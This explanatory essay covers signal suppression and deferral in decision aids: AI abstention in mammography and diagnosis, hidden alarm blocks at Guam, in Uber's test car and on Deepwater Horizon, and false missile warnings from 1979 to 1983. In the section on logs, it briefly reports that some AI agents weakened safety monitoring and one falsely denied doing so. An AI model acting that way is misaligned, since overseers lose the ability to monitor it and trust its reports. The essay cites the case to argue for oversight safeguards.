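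In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide night after night whether to pay for salting a town's roads. If they did not salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a much larger penalty. A decision aid gave them advice, with more false alarms for some groups than for others. Many false alarms made people follow the advice less and decide worse, but modest reductions in false alarms had little effect. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice made people follow it more and decide better.

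A probability lets people compare the cost of salting with the cost of leaving ice untreated. If salting costs \$1,000 and untreated ice costs \$6,000, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above about 17%. Salting is therefore the right decision on many nights when the temperature stays above freezing. People who see only "salt the roads" may call each of those nights a false alarm, but seeing a 30% chance of freezing lets them understand why the advice was sensible.

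The exact number helped these people more than it helped the loan specialists, probably because they had little evidence of their own to weigh against it. The specialists had to combine the score with an application they had just read, and people do that badly. A probability is likely to be most useful when it is a person's main evidence, as with an overnight forecast, and least useful when the person also has a strong impression of their own.

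### An AI that marked only the cases it was sure of

In a German study called PRAIM, Nora Eisemann and colleagues tested a partial form of abstention in routine breast screening (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Two radiologists independently read each woman's X-rays, as usual. The AI labelled an examination "normal" if it was confident that nothing was suspicious. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI was confident that it was suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The AI gave no label to examinations it was not confident about either way.

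The study covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, and radiologists used the AI for 260,739 of them. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 31%. The radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with the AI and 38.3 without it, so a larger share of the recalled women had cancer.

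PRAIM is far larger and more realistic than any of the experiments, and it shows that an AI can be useful while leaving its doubtful cases unmarked. Radiologists still read the unlabelled images, so no case depended on the AI giving an answer. The alert appeared only after a radiologist had reached a judgment, so it could not influence that judgment, though the "normal" label could.

PRAIM does not show that withholding a score on doubtful cases is better than showing one, because no group of radiologists saw such scores. Radiologists chose when to use the AI instead of following a random assignment, and the statistical adjustment may not have removed every resulting difference. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The study had not yet followed the women long enough to count cancers that appeared between screenings, which programmes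 use to find out what their radiologists missed.

### Why a notice can help in one setting and harm in another

When told that the AI had deferred, Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians missed more diagnoses, but Bondi and colleagues' volunteers became more accurate. The number of labels is a plausible reason. In Bondi and colleagues' Serengeti experiment, the AI gave one answer or none, while in the hospital cases a deferral appeared next to scores for other conditions. If the model scores heart failure at 85 and COPD at 10 but defers on pneumonia, the clinician already has an explanation for the patient's breathing trouble and may stop looking. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the displayed causes come to mind more easily than the missing one.

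Bedside monitors and cockpit displays show many readings at once, so they resemble the hospital cases more than the photographs. Hiding every score whenever one is doubtful would prevent this imbalance but would also hide good predictions, which had raised the clinicians' accuracy by five to seven points.

Extra effort may also help more in some tasks than in others. Someone who looks longer at a photograph may spot an animal on the horizon. The clinicians also rated cases with a deferral as slightly harder (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), but they may have had less to gain from looking again, because each case already presented the relevant test results and the difficulty was in deciding what those results meant.

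The effect of expertise is less clear. Jabbour and colleagues found that the rise in missed treatments was about the same for physicians as for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training. Experience with decision-support tools seemed to matter more. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one and by 2 points among the 78 who had. Practice may teach people what a deferral means. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

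Professionals and amateurs may also misuse a probability in different ways. The fact-checkers overrated their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists judged their own evidence fairly well but gave too little weight to the AI's. The loan specialists with less time in the industry gained more from the AI. A display that works for volunteers could fail with experienced staff, so a hospital should test the display on the people who will use it.

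The wording of the notice matters because people may draw conclusions from a deferral, sometimes with good reason. Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia. If the model defers equally often on patients with and without it, the chance of pneumonia after a deferral is still 30%. If it defers on 20% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of those without, the chance falls to 12.5%, and treating fewer of these patients may be reasonable. If those rates are reversed, the chance rises to 56%. A clinician can't tell which of these cases applies from a notice that reads "The model defers to you".

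A missing label or alert is even more ambiguous. In PRAIM, a radiologist who saw no label when first opening an examination knew only that the AI had not rated it clearly normal. The AI could be unsure, or it could be confident that something was suspicious, because its alert appeared only if the radiologist judged the examination normal. On a screen that shows only high-risk alerts, a blank can also mean that the patient is safe. Labelling the clear negatives, as PRAIM did, would rule out that meaning but add one more thing to the screen.

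A hospital could reduce guesswork by counting how often patients turn out to have the condition after a deferral and including that figure in the notice, for example: "No score. Of patients for whom the model gives no score, 30% have pneumonia." The fact-checkers saw a similar figure when the system hid the exact probability and showed them the average for the remaining cases, and their accuracy hardly fell. None of these experiments compared such a notice with a deferral alone. The notice might not be enough, since Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had confirmed that a deferral did not mean "no" and still left more patients untreated.

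## What happens when operators cannot see that a signal was suppressed

The clinicians who read "the model defers to you" at least knew that a score was missing, but in many working systems operators are not told that a signal has been suppressed. Someone turns off an alarm for a sensible reason, the people who depend on it carry on as if it were on, and most of them find out only after an accident. Official reports on three accidents record who suppressed a signal and who knew, but are less clear about how much difference the signal would have made.

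### A low-altitude warning switched off around Guam

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles from the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. In *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the US National Transportation Safety Board put the main blame on the crew. The captain was tired and descended too early during a complicated approach, and the other two crew members did not challenge him. The Board also found that the Federal Aviation Administration had contributed to the accident by deliberately suppressing a warning meant to tell controllers that an aircraft was too low.

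The warning system compares radar data with a terrain map. When an aircraft is below a safe height, or soon will be, the system alerts a controller by sound and on the screen, and the controller warns the pilots by radio. The FAA installed it at Guam in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles, but controllers thought many of its alerts were false. In 1993 the Guam facility proposed new software that blocked every alert within 54 miles, and the FAA's regional office approved it. That left alerts active only in a one-mile-wide ring at the outer edge, which was far from the airport and made up less than 4% of the original area.

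The FAA called the block on alerts temporary, but it was still in force two and a half years after Guam began using the software in February 1995. FAA evaluators noticed the block in July 1995. They recorded it as an "informational" item because the agency had no policy on operating the system, so nobody had to act. A software update in 1996 kept the block, and an evaluation in April 1997 did not mention it. The 1995 evaluators wrote that a notice to pilots had gone out, but investigators could not find one. The FAA could not document its reasons for the block, although its rules called for a short written report whenever staff suppressed these alerts. *Boeing 747-300*, the FAA's later account of the crash, mentions only "reliability concerns".

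In 1989, a USAir jet had already struck transmission cables near Kansas City, inside an area where the same kind of alert was off to reduce false alarms. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep these areas small. In January 1994, the NTSB accepted the FAA's new guidance as sufficient, and the FAA delivered the Guam software the same month.

After the Korean Air crash, investigators simulated the flight with the block removed, and the alert came 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the approach controller to call the tower, for the tower to call the crew and for the crew to climb. It probably was, but several things could have gone wrong. The alert would have sounded while the approach controller was on a call with a colleague in Oakland, which ended 56 seconds before impact. He apparently missed a silent low-altitude warning that a separate radar display showed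 for the last six seconds. The captain had also failed to react to the aircraft's own ground-proximity alerts.

The FAA restored the warning with adjusted settings 17 days after the crash, and controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, the block had prevented roughly 16,000 false alerts since February 1995. Dismissing them at ten seconds each would have taken about 44 hours. Even a modest chance of preventing the crash would have justified that time, if controllers still took the alerts seriously after so many false ones.

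### A one-second delay in a self-driving car

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a feature Uber called "action suppression". When the software calculated that only hard or abrupt braking could prevent a collision, it waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because a false detection could make the car brake hard for no reason. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

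| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts the delay, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still in the delay | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking ahead |
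| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Steers left |

The software also discarded an object's earlier positions each time it changed the object's classification. It therefore kept treating a woman who was walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object, and did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The delay itself probably made little difference. Without it, the alert would have sounded a second earlier, but the driver, who had been streaming a video on her phone, looked up at about that time anyway. The software would still not have braked hard, because it was designed not to do so when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Another setting limited how abruptly the car could brake. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within that limit from the start of the delay would have reduced the impact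 speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. The more abrupt braking that Uber allowed after the crash would have reduced it to about 23 mph.

An earlier signal could have helped much more. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. A chime when the classification changed for the second time, 4.2 seconds before impact, would have given this driver 2.1 seconds to look up and brake. But nobody has reported how often such a chime would sound on an ordinary street, and if it sounded every minute, she might have learned to ignore it.

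The NTSB found that the driver had received training and knew how the system worked. Uber's engineers knew that the car sometimes delayed braking, and she may have known too. But a driver can't tell from that knowledge alone when a delay is happening.

The car had also lost a backup, because the collision warning and automatic emergency braking fitted by Volvo, its manufacturer, switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 ways the woman might have moved, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's automatic braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

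### Gas alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed eleven workers, and the well caused the largest oil spill in US history. Michael Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that someone had deliberately set the general alarm so that it would not sound automatically. Fox News' *Rig Worker Fire Alarm System on Gulf Rig Disabled Before Oil Spill* quotes him as saying, "They did not want people woken up at 3 a.m. from false alarms." PBS's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* reports that the alarm had been set that way for a year. Williams said he had raised this with supervisors, who told him the orders were to leave it alone.

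The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) explains that gas detectors on the Deepwater Horizon set to "inhibited" still reported gas to the control panel but did not sound an alarm. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, from the maritime trade site gCaptain, notes that crews inhibit detectors for ordinary reasons, such as welding smoke or steam from a shower. The bridge could therefore see that gas had been detected while the rest of the crew heard no alarm. Anyone asleep below was relying on the bridge to raise it, probably without knowing.

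Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed Williams's account. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*, the company produced statements from crew members who had heard alarms. It also released part of an inspection report from that April, which found no inhibited gas detectors except those under repair. The Coast Guard still concluded that a number of detectors were bypassed or inoperable at the time of the explosions.

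The general alarm probably would not have saved the eleven who died. They were last seen at work on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, close to where mud and gas were coming up from the well. The Coast Guard's findings about the engines seem more important. Detectors at the air intakes could sound alarms on the bridge but could not shut the engines down automatically. Several gas alarms did reach the bridge, but the crew there had no training or procedure for deciding when to stop the engines, and nobody stopped them. An immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. The accident is evidence against hiding alarms, but it also shows that visible alarms are of little use when the crew doesn't know how to respond to them.

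### Automation that compensates without comment

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that people blame automation for accidents caused by a lack of feedback. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected the pull to the right until it could correct no further, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. The aircraft had felt normal to the crew while the autopilot was compensating, and when the autopilot reached its limit they had no time to find out why.

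Suppose an autopilot can supply 100 units of correction and a growing fault needs two more every minute. If the pilot gets a message at 20 units, there are 40 minutes left to find the cause before the autopilot reaches its limit. Without a message, the pilot has no time to find the cause before taking over an aircraft that is already badly out of balance. A stronger autopilot without a message makes this worse, because one that could supply 200 units would hide the fault for 100 minutes and then leave the pilot with twice the imbalance.

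Norman compared the autopilot with a first officer flying by hand, who would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more. In another of his cases, a flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading without knowing its cause, and the remark helped the crew discover a large leak that the autopilot had been compensating for. Neither pilot had noticed the control wheel turning slowly in front of them. In an informal repeat of the incident in a simulator, the flight engineer missed the turned wheel despite having read the report about it. Operators can miss information that is on display, as with the silent warning on the Guam controller's screen.

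One of Norman's cases involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed in Massachusetts after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made the required calls and got no answer, but the captain rarely answered them anyway, so the first officer could not tell from his silence that something was wrong.

Norman wanted automation to give a running, unobtrusive account of what it was doing, but admitted that nobody knew how to build this in general. He did not want more alarms, and called their overuse a good example of how not to inform people. He thought designers tend to leave feedback out because the automation works without it. In a later essay, he added that automation is most dangerous when it mostly works, because its supervisors become complacent. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the driver spent about a third of the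 trip that ended in the crash looking down. Norman's evidence is a handful of incidents, which show how silence can leave a crew unprepared but not how often it does.

### Errors that never enter the count

Staff who check a false alarm find nothing wrong and complain, but when a filter suppresses a real alarm, they don't hear it and so don't know to complain. Suppose a hospital tries two filters on a ward whose monitors produce 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are real.

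| | Alarms staff hear | Real ones among them | Share that are real | Real alarms dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| Mild filter | 190 | 90 | 47% | 10 |
| Strict filter | 80 | 60 | 75% | 40 |

Staff can fill in every column except the last. From what they hear, the strict filter looks best of the three, although it drops four times as many real alarms as the mild one. Medical researchers call a similar distortion verification bias. When doctors confirm the diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive, the test appears to miss fewer cases than it does.

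Some of the 40 lost alarms will result in visible harm to patients, but an investigator then has to connect the harm with an alarm that never sounded. That is easier after an air crash, such as Air France 447, than after a death on a ward for very sick people, where deaths are common.

The problem gets worse if developers retrain the filter on the alarms that staff answered. That data excludes the alarms the filter wrongly dropped, which are its worst mistakes, so it may go on to drop more like them. At Guam, anyone judging the block by the number of nuisance alerts would have considered it a complete success for two and a half years.

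### Logs, samples, tests and notices

The simplest remedy is to log every dropped output, with the time, the reading and the rule that blocked it. Guam's system kept records of its alerts, but they contained nothing for flight 801 because the software had prevented the alert from being generated. Investigators had to simulate the flight to find out what alert the controller should have heard.

The component that suppresses a signal should not be able to alter the log. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had weakened safety monitoring and that one had falsely denied it.

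Few hospitals have the staff time to review every entry, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose a filter drops 9,000 alarms a month and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take 300 hours, while checking a random 300 would take ten. If six of the 300 are real, the filter is dropping about 180 real alarms a month, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 390. That estimate is precise enough for the hospital to know it has a serious problem.

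Sampling works badly when real alarms are extremely rare. If one of Guam's 16,000 blocked alerts was real, a random sample of 300 would have had less than a 2% chance of including it. Feeding the system a known emergency and checking whether the alarm sounds works better for such alarms. A single simulated low approach would have revealed the Guam block on any day after February 1995. After the crash, the FAA planned to test its low-altitude warnings with real flights when it commissioned a new radar and periodically afterwards.

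Tests also catch undocumented suppression. While investigating a 1996 crash in Maryland, the NTSB found that someone had covered the only low-altitude alarm speaker in a radar room with heavy paper and what looked like masking tape. In September 1999, two years after the Guam crash, FAA managers told the NTSB that the island's control tower was receiving audible alerts, but it was not. The equipment was there, but the tower could get the sound only if the approach controllers transferred responsibility for an aircraft's radar data, which they did not do. The FAA fixed this within a month of the managers' statement.

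Showing operators a notice that a filter is on, with a count of what it has blocked, takes even less work. The US aircraft rule already requires such a notice when pilots silence an alert. A notice also needs someone responsible for acting on it and, preferably, an expiry date, like the timer on a shelved alarm. FAA evaluators recorded that Guam's warning was off, but nothing changed as a result.

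There is some evidence that looking for suppressed or faulty alarms finds them. After the crash, a check of the FAA's 192 low-altitude systems reported that all but two were working. A closer review that included staff interviews then found three sites with wrongly set altitudes, two of them hundreds of feet too low. This is a reason to prefer thorough tests to superficial checks, but it does not show how many accidents either would prevent. None of these cases tested logging or sampling separately, so the argument for both rests mostly on arithmetic.

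Uber's experience is the closest thing to a trial of removing suppression. After the fatal crash in 2018, the company shortened the one-second delay, monitored the effect and then removed the delay. It reported no increase in false alarms. By then it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and improved how the software tracked objects, so the delay may still have been useful in 2018, but Uber could have tried shortening it before the crash.

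### What the accident reports leave out

Accident reports are a biased sample of suppressed alarms, just as they are of self-checks. If turning off a nuisance alarm lets a controller notice a real conflict between two aircraft, there is no crash, so nobody writes an accident report. Suppose 1,000 sites suppress an alarm, which causes one fatal accident and prevents five others by reducing distraction. Investigators will write several hundred pages about the accident that happened without ever identifying the five that were prevented. Three accident reports therefore cannot show whether suppression does more harm than good. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar sites with and without suppression.

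The reasons for suppression in these cases were also better than they look in hindsight. In the year and a half before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking, but a car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles is likely to have more rear-end collisions. Sleep also matters on an oil rig, because workers woken every night by false alarms will make mistakes, just as fatigue contributed to the captain's errors on flight 801.

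These reasons can justify silencing an alarm, but they rarely justify hiding that it is silent. If the Guam controllers' screens had shown a line of text saying the warning was off, every shift would have known, and the controllers would still have been spared the 18 alarms a day. Uber's delay is a harder case because it lasted only a second and any notice of it would itself have been an alarm. But a false chime is much less dangerous than a false emergency stop, so Uber could have sounded the chime immediately and delayed only the braking.

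## Whether anyone downstream can check: missile warning from 1979 to 1983

Officers who receive a missile warning cannot check it directly, because any missiles would be thousands of miles away. By contrast, a nurse can check a heart alarm by looking at the patient, and controllers at Guam could have checked a low-altitude alert by radioing the crew. The officers can only compare the warning with readings from other instruments. Whether they can catch a false warning depends on which instruments they have and whether one fault could affect all of them.

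### Two kinds of sensor and four command posts

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by the US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, describes how the United States watched for missiles. Satellites detected the infrared light from a missile's burning motor shortly after launch. Minutes later, ground radars could track the missile itself. Engineers call this dual phenomenology, or detection by two physical effects. Most things that fool one kind of sensor do not fool the other. Sunlight can look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. A falling piece of an old rocket can look like a missile on radar, but the satellites will not have detected a recent launch.

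Missile warning data went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, received data from every sensor and sent its analysis to the other three: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. These three also received data directly from the satellites and from the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles, so their staff could compare NORAD's analysis with some of the readings behind it. They depended on NORAD for data from the radars that tracked land-based missiles.

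Staff at the four posts judged doubtful signals together, in three levels of conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate a signal. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to protect US forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

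In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences, more than four a day, and another 78 on possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Senators Hart and Goldwater explain in their October 1980 report that the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up other sources of infrared light. Between January 1979 and the report, only four events led to a threat assessment conference. In two of them the sensors had detected something real, in one case a falling rocket body and in the other a Soviet training launch on an unusual path. The other two began in NORAD's own computers.

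Checking a warning against a second physical effect can make it far more reliable, but a shared computer can remove that benefit, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack in a given year was 1 in 1,000 and there were 78 possible threats a year. Each threat then had about a 1 in 78,000 chance of being an attack. If the radars always tracked real missiles and wrongly confirmed only one false threat in a million, a confirmed threat would be real about 93% of the time. But if one false threat in 1,000 came from a computer fault that put missiles on both the satellite and the radar displays, a confirmed threat would be real only about 1% of the time.

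### Test data on a live system

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a simulated Soviet mass attack as if it were real. Staff were testing the simulation software on NORAD's live computers, and its data got into the regular warning display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war, without the president on board. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

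NORAD had recognised the danger of testing on the live system and asked for a separate computer, but it did not get the money. After the alarm, the government installed a test facility at another site for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

One account of a false alarm from this period shows how much can depend on a second source. Robert Gates, later CIA director, wrote that a 3 a.m. phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, with a report of about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski intended to phone the president, a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates these calls to November 1979. However, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by Pavel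 Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, links the 3 a.m. call to June 1980. The hour and the jump in numbers fit the June alarm.

### Zeros that turned into 2s

NORAD sent the other command posts a continuous stream of messages so that they would notice if a line failed and not mistake the silence for the absence of an attack. These test messages used the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages failed and began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

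NORAD's analysis was correct throughout, and the fault came afterward. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff saw no missiles while displays at other posts showed hundreds. The messages had no field to mark them as tests, as the validity field in aircraft data can. A fail-silent unit would have stopped sending, and the other posts would have noticed.

The trouble began on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's briefly showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, though NORAD began a technical investigation. The main alarm followed on 3 June. Podvig reconstructed its timeline from declassified documents, which disagree on some details.

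| Time (a.m.) | Displays | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC sees two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC phones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 to 2:29 | SAC's display clears | NORAD reports "all clear", and the crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC sees 2,020 land-based missiles | |
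| 2:37 | The Pentagon sees 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Soon afterwards, a display shows 220 land-based missiles that have already landed | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD gives a formal "no" |
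| 2:57 to 2:58 | | The conference ends, followed by SAC's alert |

### How the staff recognised the error

Air Force personnel told Senate investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Their reasons were that the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

The disagreement between posts was a useful clue only because the chip damaged each post's messages differently. A fault earlier in the chain would have sent the same false numbers to every post. That is roughly what happened in November 1979, when the same simulated attack appeared on screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. The pattern was presumably believable too, since the software was imitating a Soviet attack. Of the three reasons, only the absence of missiles on the sensors would have exposed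 both errors.

Direct access to the sensors was therefore the most valuable check. SAC's staff could look at the satellite and radar data for submarine-launched missiles without asking NORAD. When the display switched to land-based missiles, they could still see the satellite data but had to ask NORAD what the other radars showed. NORAD could answer because its displays were separate from the messages it was sending.

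### Why the alert lasted half an hour

Although the staff recognised the error within minutes, the alert lasted 33 minutes. At 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level threat assessment conference. Such a conference automatically sets off protective measures, so another command aircraft took off. Hart and Goldwater say the officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers that explanation too generous.

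NORAD had already given an "all clear" and an assessment by phone before it gave the formal "no". Podvig could not find out why the earlier answers were not enough. He suspects that the checklists assumed any warning might be real and gave the operators no way to say "I don't trust this thing". SAC had a separate procedure and ended its alert a minute after the conference.

To find the fault, NORAD put its computers back into the arrangement it had used on 3 June, and on the afternoon of 6 June the same thing happened again. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft. The conference took two minutes this time, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13, until three minutes after the false readings stopped.

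Podvig finds it hard to justify a second engine start when everyone knew the system was producing errors. In SAC's defence, a known fault does not prove the next warning is false, and the crews could easily shut their engines down again. The long wait afterwards is harder to defend, because even after NORAD had formally ruled out an attack, SAC kept crews on alert over a display it had no reason to trust.

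Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite error. They asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that came after a burst of false data, while everyone was searching for the fault. Nobody can tell from these alarms, because every warning in these years was false and a command post that dismissed them all would have been right every time.

### Four changes after June 1980

Hart and Goldwater list four main changes, each of which dealt with a different weakness.

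| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Nothing checked that a message left NORAD as its computers had written it | Software traces each message through its preparation and checks the output against the input |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display at NORAD shows the outgoing messages |
| The line test looked like an attack report | The line test reports only the state of the line, and any message with numbers of missiles sets off an alert at NORAD |
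| SAC sent crews to their aircraft on any sign of attack | Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer first compares NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors |

The new line-test format deals most directly with the June fault, since a stray 2 in a message about the state of the line cannot look like a missile. The other changes also protect against faults that nobody has foreseen, which mattered because investigators were not certain they had found the whole cause. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain displays of six or 9,000 missiles.

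NORAD also added error-detecting codes, which work like the checksum on a copied file. These codes catch only errors introduced after the computer calculates the code. If the message already contains a false 2 at that point, the code will match and the receiver will accept the message. The software that compares each outgoing message with the original input catches this kind of error, which is consistent with the end-to-end argument of Saltzer and colleagues.

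GAO traced the alarms of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing messages, and considered them preventable. It did not consider the March 1980 alarm preventable. In that case, a radar tracked a real Soviet missile whose path could have ended in the United States, and GAO wrote that no system could cover every exception.

### How much the human check proved

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the false data correctly and only people could order a response. Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. GAO, however, wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

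According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials blamed cheap chips and misplaced tapes for problems in the design of the whole system. He also said the result might have been worse if a Soviet missile test had taken place at the same time. This was a realistic possibility. If the training launch of March 1980 had happened during the June fault, the satellites and radars would have shown real missiles while the displays multiplied their number, and the staff would have lost their best reason for dismissing the warning.

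All these alarms also occurred when a surprise attack seemed unlikely. In a crisis, officers might have reason to think an attack 100 times as likely, and evidence that easily justified dismissing a warning in June 1980 might not be enough. The correct dismissals are therefore good evidence that the checks worked in peacetime, but weak evidence of how they would work in a crisis.

The Soviet Union was also downstream, and it had far fewer ways to check. Its officers might have seen US bombers preparing to take off, but they could not see NORAD's sensors or phone its staff. When reporters asked whether this could set off a chain reaction of alerts, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

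### Sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a US missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow where staff validated the satellites' warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the most detailed technical explanation, which is that high clouds above a missile base in Montana probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor.

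The satellite's designers had it view the missile fields at a shallow angle so that reflected sunlight would pass through a lot of air, which would absorb it. But high clouds sit above much of that air, and near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The shallow angle made this rare case worse. As more clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches, so the five reports were not independent evidence.

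Petrov later recalled that the satellites had reported the missiles with "the highest degree of certainty". He judged the warning false anyway, mainly because he expected the United States to begin a war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing.

The radars were a weak check at that stage because they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon. They could give up to 15 minutes of warning, compared with about 30 for the satellites, so for roughly the first 15 minutes a radar would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming. Petrov's argument about numbers was a sensible plausibility check based on thin evidence, but it did not prove the alarm false and could have led him to dismiss a real but unusual attack.

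The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields. It also used infrared, but it viewed the fields from such a different angle that sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once. Sensors that measure the same physical effect can still check each other if the likely cause of error affects only one of them.

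### Did Petrov withhold the alarm?

In the popular account, Petrov saved the world by keeping the warning to himself. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) says he decided not to report it up the chain of command. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, writes that he "did not report an incoming attack".

Podvig gives a different account, in which the computer automatically sent the alarm to higher command centres once it had classified the signal as a launch. Petrov then called his superiors and insisted that the alarm was false. If this is right, he was adding context, because his superiors had both the alarm and his reasons for doubting it.

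The evidence favours the version in which Petrov reported a false alarm. Forden and colleagues wrote that Petrov "took no action", but they also thought the warnings might have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered its officers calling him for information. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence units, said he was the first to hear Petrov's report. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) also describes Petrov as reporting a false alert. Messmer's wording could fit either account, because Petrov did not report an attack in either one.

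The difference matters to anyone who uses Petrov as a model for an automatic filter. If he had kept the alarm to himself and been wrong, his superiors would have lost about half their warning time. If he passed on the alarm along with his judgment, they could still wait for the radars and overrule him.

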